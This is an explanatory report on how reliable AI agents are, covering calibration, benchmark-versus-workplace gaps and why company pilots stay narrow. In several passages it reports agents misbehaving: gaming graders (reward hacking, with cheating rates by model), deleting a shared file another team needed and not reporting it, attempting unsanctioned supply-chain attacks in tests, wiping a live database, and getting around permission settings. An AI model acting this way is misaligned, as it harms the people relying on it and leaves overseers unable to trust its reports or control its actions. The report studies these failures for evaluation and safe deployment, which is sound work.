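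The result may also depend on how the researchers obtained the confidence scores. They asked each agent to rate its own work afterwards, and the PREreview reviewer notes that the wording of such a question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues considered having a second model judge the work, training a separate program to predict failures, and examining the model's internal calculations. They chose self-assessment because users of commercial models can't see those calculations, and the other methods add cost or need labelled examples. A shop with thousands of past refunds has such examples, so it might predict its agent's failures better than the agent can.

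A confident mistake can cost a company money even when the system takes no actions. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, which was contrary to the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the mistake and ordered it to pay damages.

### Do newer models cheat less?

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. It might tamper with the program that grades it, reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Reward hacking makes an agent less reliable, but a success rate can hide this because the grader may count the run as a pass.

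In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

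| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ widely between developers, and they can differ just as much between models from the same developer. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A firm therefore can't judge a model by its developer, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

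Small differences in the table mean little, and the order of the leading models could easily change if the test were repeated. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each scenario had a single variant, one cheating run in the whole test would give a score of 0.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its tracker also covers other hazards, and the models rank differently on some of them. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads. A low cheating rate therefore does not mean that a model is safe in every respect.

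Newer models do not always behave better. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this model overstepped its task in simulated security tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such actions, to see what the model would attempt without them. The comparison did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the later version that did best in Gray Swan's test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do.

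### Which aspects improve with capability?

Correlations calculated from the Princeton tracker's scores measure how closely each aspect of reliability follows the success rate. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

| Measurement | Correlation with success rate |
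|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Rule-following | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Severity of violations | 0.28 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.13 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.05 |

Rule-following is the aspect of reliability that most clearly improves with capability. Some of this correlation may come from counting the same mistake twice, since a refund of the wrong amount both fails the task and breaks a rule. Calibration correlates even more strongly with capability, but part of that correlation is automatic, because an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated when it succeeds more often, even if its confidence stays the same.

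Outcome consistency has a U-shaped relationship with accuracy, which the modest correlation does not show. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87, but the least accurate one also scored 0.80, because it consistently failed. The ten in between scored from 0.55 to 0.73. An agent may therefore become less consistent as it starts to succeed at a task some of the time, then more consistent as it masters the task. METR's time horizons fit the second half of this pattern, since the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has grown along with the length they complete half the time.

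Robustness to rewording was almost uncorrelated with the success rate. The agent most robust to rewording succeeded on only 50% of tasks, while the agent with the highest overall reliability lost about a sixth of its successes after rewording. The near-zero correlation for tool faults is less informative, because the test was easy and most agents scored close to the maximum. Discrimination is a borderline case, and the most accurate agent had one of the two lowest scores for it.

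These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because newer models were also trained differently. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately worked on calibration and rule-following, but companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this. If they did, discrimination and robustness to rewording might also improve once developers train for them.

For now, a shop that moves to a more capable model can reasonably expect fewer failed refunds and fewer broken rules. It should still test the new model on requests in customers' own words and keep its checks even when the agent sounds sure.

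## How do test scores compare with results in real work?

AI agents complete much less of the work people give them than benchmark scores suggest, at least in AI research, where companies have published detailed figures. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Benchmark-based estimates suggest that comparable models finish tasks of about six hours 80% of the time. Some of this gap reflects real weaknesses in the agents, and some comes from differences in how researchers chose, timed and graded the tasks.

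### OpenAI's record of its own work

The 46% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents. The tasks were jobs that staff needed done, not test exercises. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said that an AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person.

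EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. These figures are not directly comparable with the September ones because OpenAI had since updated its method.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

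The classifier can't always determine how a task ended, and the September report left out the unclear cases. If 40 tasks in 100 are classified as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as unclear, the success rate among the clear cases is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

An apparent success can also turn out to be a failure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published three mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model and withdrew them the next day because of a sign error. A grader might well have passed all three on the day of release.

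The November figures count only tasks that agents completed alone. According to the September report, humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. If that was still true in October, counting tasks completed with help would raise the success rate for such tasks to more than 70%, over twice the rate for agents working alone. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two methods.

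In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail most half-day tasks when nobody directs it.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…*, presents the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate, although the other 75% may include many tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

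Researchers evidently find agents useful despite these success rates. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. In interviews, however, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

### A gap of 33 times or more

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares in-house results from OpenAI and Google with what benchmarks would predict. Google's results come from its model card, a document describing Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time.

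The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is indirect. Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, then uses estimates that convert a model's ECI score into its likely time horizon on METR's tasks. Naam also includes *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Source of the predicted horizon | Compared with OpenAI's in-house horizon | Compared with Google's |
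|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| ECI score of the best model on 1 September | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| *AI 2027* | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Naam puts the converted horizon of the best model at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 gives an in-house horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. The predicted horizons of the matching models would then be a little over six hours.

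An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because agents also fail some short tasks and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to those failures. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a similar result.

| Horizon estimated from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
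|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the three to four months that METR found for recent models on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones.

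The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because they come from extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. METR's 50% horizons are usually about five times as long as its 80% horizons, so a model with a predicted 80% horizon of six and a half hours would have a 50% horizon of about 33 hours. That is 15 times the in-house figure, compared with 33 times at 80%.

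### Is the benchmark figure right?

Naam acknowledges the objection that ECI may not be the best measure. A model can have a high ECI score because it is good at mathematics or answering questions, neither of which guarantees that it can finish a long programming task. The best model's converted horizon is also well above 16 hours, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable beyond that length.

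Some of the gap remains without the conversion. METR directly measured an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. That is about five times OpenAI's in-house figure of 12 minutes for October, when OpenAI's researchers had newer models.

Another objection is that Anthropic's agents may be far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little Anthropic data and criticises the company for not publishing more. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so nobody can convert it into a success rate or a time horizon. Even if Anthropic's agents were much better, that wouldn't explain why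 OpenAI's and Google's models do worse at work than their benchmark scores predict.

### Who chooses the tasks?

Staff change which tasks they give agents as they learn what agents can do, and OpenAI cautions that this may have affected the trend. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing code to run models. If monitoring makes up a tenth of delegated tasks and coding the rest, the overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring's share rises to half, the overall rate rises to 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task. That increase is almost as large as the actual rise from 23% to 46%.

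The change could also have gone the other way. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder jobs, which lowers its success rate and hides some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a similar shift among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI did, removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

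To separate the effect of better agents from that of staff choosing better tasks to delegate, OpenAI could give the October agents a random sample of the tasks that staff delegated in March. It would need to restore the code and data to their March state and make sure the agents couldn't find the finished work.

### What if some of the tasks were impossible?

A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR checks its tasks before using them, but nobody does this for tasks in a real workplace. A few impossible tasks can make the measured 80% horizon much shorter.

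If a share q of tasks is impossible at every length, METR's formula for the length of task at which an agent reaches a success rate s becomes

t = h × ((1 − q)/s − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon on the tasks that are possible, and β is the slope of the curve. With a β of 0.86, the typical value in METR's original paper, the effect is as follows.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
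|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times too short | 2.2 times too short |
| 15% | 1.5 times too short | 5 times too short |
| 19% | 1.7 times too short | 33 times too short |
| 20% | 1.8 times too short | no 80% horizon at any length |

If 19% of the tasks that OpenAI's staff delegated were impossible, that alone could produce the whole 33-fold gap, but no estimate of the true share has been published. The gap could arise in the same way if the classifier marks some successes as failures, or if agents sometimes need a permission that only a person can give.

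But impossible tasks can't explain much of the gap at 50%. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, a 15-fold gap would shrink only to about ninefold. Failures also matter to a manager whatever the cause, because staff still have to deal with what the agent did before it failed.

### Whose hours?

"A two-hour task" may also mean different things on the two sides of Naam's comparison. METR pays skilled people to do unfamiliar tasks, while OpenAI's researchers work with code and experiments they know well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a few real issues from METR's own software. The same job could therefore count as 30 minutes of work in one data set and several hours in another.

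This difference could account for much of the remaining gap if OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows the project, but none of it if they assume a skilled outsider. Machine estimates of human time add further uncertainty. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark, changing how such estimates were made changed the time horizons by a factor of about three to eight.

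Naam's ratios are therefore a poor guide to how much benchmarks overstate performance. Several of the possible errors could each change the ratios severalfold, and most would mean that the true gap is smaller than the ratios suggest. But none of the objections changes the finding that OpenAI's agents, working alone, failed more than half of the half-day tasks that expert users chose to give them. A benchmark horizon of six hours would have badly misled anyone planning to use agents without supervision.

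### Why test tasks are easier than real ones

Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can grade, which rules out much of what people do at work. Naam describes this as a selection bias towards "cut and dry" tasks. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, so models often get the most training in the skills that are easiest to test.

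Automated tests may also check only part of what makes work acceptable. METR asked people who maintain open-source software to review changes written by agents up to late 2025, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-Bench Verified. A change can fix the reported fault but be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. The agents could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would, so some of the rejected changes may have needed only small repairs.

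Test tasks also come with complete instructions. The simulated customer in τ-bench has a script with one correct outcome, but a real manager might ask an agent to "sort out the returns problem" without saying whether the problem is cost, speed or complaints. METR's original paper rated how "messy" its tasks were, using features such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Even the messiest were tidier than most research projects. Models did much worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, though they improved at a similar pace on both.

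Real work also requires local knowledge. An experienced employee at the shop knows that one supplier's chairs often arrive missing a bolt, so a customer who wants to return a "broken" chair may only need a spare part. Nobody wrote this down, so the agent can't look it up. The gap between METR's contractors and maintainers suggests that such knowledge helps even skilled people. An agent may start each task without it unless someone supplies it.

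These explanations are plausible, but researchers have not yet shown how much each contributes. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an attempt to explain why models do better on some of METR's tasks than their length would predict. For four models, the analysis compared the actual success rate on each task with the rate predicted from the task's length. The analysis then tested whether the difference was linked to features such as the task's similarity to the model's training and how easily an agent could check its exact score. The first results looked unpromising, perhaps partly because every task in METR's test was already checkable, which left little variation to study.

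In research, a good intermediate result may not carry over to the finished work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, describes a study in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher, so a benchmark that scored only the proposals would have given the opposite result.

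The same review reports that agents did better than human experts on AI research tasks when both had little time, and worse when both had a lot. These tests are weak evidence about current agents because they used models from 2024 and 2025, and the reviewers found no later results. In tests from 2026, agents also failed where real research differs from the benchmark setting. On NatureBench, a set of tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals, agents matched the published results in only a minority of cases.

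### Testing judgement

METR has begun to test work that programs can't easily grade. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in their November 2026 update, and in its title they describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The researchers do similar work every day, so they knew what a useful design would look like. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

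On the design task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This improvement is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful, unless METR required more of a useful design than reaching the bar. The safest reading is that the best models are now close to producing designs that would help METR's staff, but can't yet do so reliably.

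Pass-or-fail grading can also hide improvement. Suppose researchers rate designs from 0 to 10 and would use only those that score at least 7. If successive models score 2, 4 and 6, the share of useful designs stays at zero, and the next model may seem to acquire the skill suddenly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a real example in which models had to program an experiment about AI systems debating each other. The models improved steadily long before their results would have been useful to someone working on the problem.

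Agents that score zero on a judgement task may still be improving, but a gain of a few points may not make their work good enough for a firm to use. Reporting both the average rating and the share of work that meets the required standard would help. However, human grading is slow, and experts may disagree about what counts as good. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

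This uncertainty also affects claims about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In a separate study, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI points out that the study was not a controlled experiment and that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

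### When tests make agents look worse

Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. In an extreme case, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. If every error had caused a correct run to fail, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. The actual effect was probably smaller, because an agent can still pass an ambiguous task by choosing the interpretation the grader expects.

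Faulty tasks limit a benchmark score just as impossible tasks limit success in real work, and they distort the scores of reliable agents the most. The table assumes that 10% of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answer keys and that agents always fail those tasks.

| Success rate on sound tasks | Benchmark score | True failure rate | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
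| 95% | 85.5% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 1% | 10.9% |

Tasks with faulty answer keys have little effect on a weak agent's score, but they account for about nine in ten of the apparent failures of an agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time. Two agents with true failure rates of 5% and 1% would seem fairly similar on such a test, although one makes five times as many mistakes as the other. Answer keys that were accurate enough to test the agents of 2024 may be too unreliable to test those of 2026.

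Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower an agent's score. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it changed or removed some that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and others that an agent could pass by exploiting the grader. Correcting a confusing description tends to raise scores and closing a loophole tends to lower them, so a developer can't assume that fixing a benchmark will improve an agent's score.

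Tests can be stricter than work in other ways. A τ-bench run fails if the agent makes one wrong change, even one a shop could reverse in a minute. An agent taking SWE-Bench Verified has no colleague to consult, while OpenAI's researchers often step in to steer their agents. Staff can also avoid giving an agent the jobs it does badly, but a benchmark includes them all. An agent that scores 50% on a mixed test may succeed much more often in a workplace that uses it only for tasks like monitoring.

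A team can find out whether its test overstates or understates an agent's failure rate by having someone who knows the work review a random sample of the results. If 20 of 100 runs fail and the reviewer finds that the agent was right in 12 of them, the corrected failure rate is 8%. The reviewer has to check the passes too. If four of the 80 passing runs contain a mistake that the grader missed, the failure rate rises to 12%.

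## Why do organisations keep agent pilots narrow?

Most agents that companies used in 2025 took only a few steps before a person checked their work, and many couldn't change anything important without approval. The teams that built them often gave unreliability as the reason. But pilots (limited trials with real users or real work) can also stay small because a company's records are disorganised or nobody can show that the agent saves money.

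### What companies let agents do

The most detailed account comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents already in a pilot or in full use. Respondents could skip questions, so most figures are based on fewer answers.

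| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the agent's results | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A language model checks the agent's results | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| Developers fix the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
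| The team has no benchmark for its agent | 75% | 20 interviews |

One of the agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's cover, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Under the distinction in Anthropic's guide for programmers, this system is partly a workflow. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems.

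The 15 teams without a benchmark compared different versions of the agent in use, asked users for feedback and monitored the results. Building a benchmark can take months of collecting and labelling examples. Most of these agents also work in areas where mistakes are slow to appear. Automated tests can catch a coding error within minutes, but people may notice an error in an insurance request only through a financial loss or a delayed approval. Human checks partly make up for the missing tests.

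Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the biggest challenge in developing agents, but their survey supports this only weakly. Eleven of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, a category that also includes speed, computing resources and the capacity to serve more users. With so few answers, the true share could be from about 20% to 60%. The interviews support the conclusion better, because teams described deliberately giving up some autonomy to get more consistent behaviour.

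The researchers found most participants through their professional networks and technical events, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. They also chose teams whose agents had reached real users, so the study can't show that restrictions make agents succeed. Abandoned agents may have had the same restrictions. The study is also old for this field. The leading models teams used then included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and companies may have loosened their limits since.

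### How teams limit the damage

The interviewed teams used several kinds of restriction, and each leaves some risk.

| Restriction | Example from the interviews | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent investigates a software fault and writes a report, and engineers decide what to do | A wrong report misleads the engineers |
| Sandbox | An agent rewrites code in a copy of the system, which goes live only after automated checks | The checks miss a fault |
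| Limited tools | Programmers put a layer of simple tools between the agent and the live systems | The agent uses a permitted tool wrongly |
| The user's own permissions | An agent can open only what the employee using it can open | The employee has access to too much |
| Internal users first | An agent answers employees before it answers customers | Customers ask for things that employees never did |

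Six teams gave their agents read-only access, the most common technical restriction. A refund agent with this access could look up the order and draft a decision, but a member of staff would have to make the payment. The team that gave its agent the same permissions as its employees found this difficult, because the agent could get around the settings when the permissions on tools and documents conflicted.

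In the survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. Teams said they often started with employees because mistakes would do less harm and a colleague could step in. Even agents for outside users usually assisted an expert, such as a nurse, who made the final decision.

### What has changed since 2025?

Companies outside the technology industry still set firm limits. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reviewed agents at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers in November. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in chains to help prepare credit memos, but staff are still responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results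 come from the companies or their suppliers. This is good reason to distrust claims about savings, but less reason to doubt that people make the final decisions.

Programmers give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. But people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions.

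The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude judged each action individually, without seeing the whole system around the agent. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are less informative about uses such as refunds or insurance.

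Surveys suggest that more companies are moving past the pilot stage. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 29% of financial firms were piloting agents and 23% had gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of respondents from companies with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Their survey comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI.

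Neither survey gives the share of pilots that reach full use, because both describe organisations at a single moment. Such a snapshot can look discouraging even if every pilot eventually succeeds. For example, if each pilot took a year and the number of new pilots doubled every six months, three-quarters of all pilots ever started would still be running at any given time.

Some companies may also be pulling back. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. Such a large fall in one month could partly reflect a change in who answered.

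### Starting small when the failure rate is unknown

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with government security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, beginning with low-risk tasks. It also recommends putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until methods of testing agents mature.

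Keeping a pilot narrow can make sense even if the agent is probably reliable. A company's expected loss is the number of cases multiplied by the failure rate and the average cost of a failure. The company doesn't know the failure rate at the start, but it can control how many cases the agent handles and limit how much each failure can cost.

Suppose a refund agent saves a shop 50 cents of staff time per request, and a wrong refund costs $200 on average. The shop could give the agent all 300,000 of its monthly requests, or run a pilot with 3,000 requests and a refund tool capped at $50 per order. The table shows the shop's gain or loss after a month, assuming every wrong refund in the pilot costs the full $50.

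| True failure rate | All 300,000 requests | Pilot with 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $144,000 gain | $1,485 gain |
| 0.1% | $90,000 gain | $1,350 gain |
| 1% | $450,000 loss | no gain or loss |
| 5% | $2,850,000 loss | $6,000 loss |

Even if the agent got every request in the pilot wrong, the wrong refunds would cost at most $150,000. The pilot would also help the shop learn about the agent, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would make about 30 mistakes in 3,000 requests, and the shop could hardly miss them if it looked.

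A full launch would produce the same evidence sooner, so the value of the pilot depends on how quickly the shop notices mistakes. With a 1% failure rate, the agent would make about 100 wrong refunds on the first day of a full launch. The shop would lose $15,000 if it noticed and stopped the agent that evening, but $450,000 if it noticed only when it closed its monthly accounts.

Suppose the shop believes the failure rate is either 0.1% or 1%. If mistakes take a month to surface, a full launch is better on average only when the chance of the 1% rate is below about 16%. If mistakes surface within a day, that threshold rises to about 86%. A small shop might still prefer the pilot, since it might not survive the larger loss. The effect of detection time helps explain why coding agents, whose mistakes often show up quickly in automated tests, have more freedom than agents that handle insurance.

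Limiting the number of cases makes enormous damage less likely, but it isn't enough if a single case can cause it. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with one request, and it could have done so in a pilot of any size. Organisations can protect against such losses by limiting the agent's permissions.

Step limits give people a chance to correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. An agent with a 1% chance of a damaging error at each step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If a person reviews the work after every ten steps and corrects 80% of the stretches that contain an error, the success rate rises to 82%. But the company must pay for ten reviews per task, which may cost more than the agent saves.

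### Is unreliability the main reason?

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tests leading models in realistic simulated work, argues that gaps in what models can do help explain why companies restrict them. This is plausible, but the paper bases the argument on its own test results and the survey by Pan and colleagues. It doesn't test whether companies would widen their pilots with better models.

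Differences between companies suggest that the models are not the only reason pilots stay narrow. Large and small companies can buy the same models, yet in McKinsey's survey only the large ones increased their use of agents. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of fintechs (young financial technology firms) were adopting agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. Larger firms have more money and engineers, while fintechs have fewer old computer systems to work around. Reliability may still explain some of this advantage, because good engineers can build better safeguards around the same model.

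The main obstacle companies name depends on what they are asked. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms chose unreliable output as a risk of AI, second only to data privacy at 74%. But it wasn't among the six most common answers when firms were asked about their difficulties in adopting AI. For that question, 41% named a shortage of skilled people, 40% data, 28% technology and infrastructure, 24% measuring the results, and 23% law and regulation. Both questions covered AI in general, so the answers may be different for agents.

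Poor data and difficult integration can delay a pilot even if the agent makes no mistakes. Lorica reports that Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years combining customer records and replacing disconnected systems before it launched an agent for supporters. Without that work, no model could have found a supporter's ticket in a system it couldn't reach. Bad data also makes agents less reliable, as the tests with outdated airline policies showed. An engineer might call such a failure unreliability, and a manager might call it a data problem.

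Organisations may also keep pilots narrow because the benefit of agents is unclear. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of firms and 76% of large institutions found it difficult to measure the value of AI. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how companies including Adobe and the mining firm Freeport-McMoRan moved towards fewer, more targeted uses of agents to get a financial return. A company may therefore keep an agent's scope narrow because it has learned where the agent is useful, rather than because it fears mistakes.

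Unreliability also reduces the benefit of using an agent. If a clerk takes five minutes to process a refund and four minutes to check the agent's work, the agent saves only one minute. The company may conclude that the agent isn't worth the money, although a more reliable one would be.

Some companies stop at a pilot because they don't know who would pay for a serious mistake. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility for harm from AI on the financial institution that uses it, but only 18% of firms agreed. The firms' most common answer (35%) was that it should depend on the case. A lower failure rate would mean fewer disputes, but it wouldn't settle who is liable. Still, the evidence that law and governance are the main obstacle is fairly weak. Among the 29 people who ranked their challenges for Pan and colleagues, 17% put compliance and user trust first and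 3% put governance first. But most of that survey's respondents were technical staff, and a company's lawyers might have answered differently.

Unreliability probably explains how companies restrict agents better than it explains how many pilots stall. Companies limit an agent to read-only access mainly because they worry about what it might do, either by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. The restriction doesn't repair bad records or show that the agent saves money. Whether a pilot grows may depend just as much on the company's data, staff and expected savings.

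### Did 95% of pilots fail?

The best-known figure on stalled pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote the report for Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. According to the report's summary, 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Many news outlets reported that 95% of AI pilots were failing, which the data don't show.

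Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Wiblin (2026) points out that 80% of the organisations had never run such a pilot. The success rate was therefore 5% among all organisations, but about 25% among those that had run a pilot.

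| Organisations included | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All organisations | 5% |
| Those that investigated a task-specific tool | 8% |
| Those that piloted one | 25% |

The last row is the closest to a success rate for pilots, but it counts organisations, so a company with one success in ten pilots counts the same as a company whose only pilot succeeded.

A tool counted as a success only if users or executives described its effect on productivity or profit as "marked and sustained". The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon for complex systems. A tool that staff used every day would count as a failure if it had only broken even by then, or if it had produced a return but nobody had noticed a marked effect.

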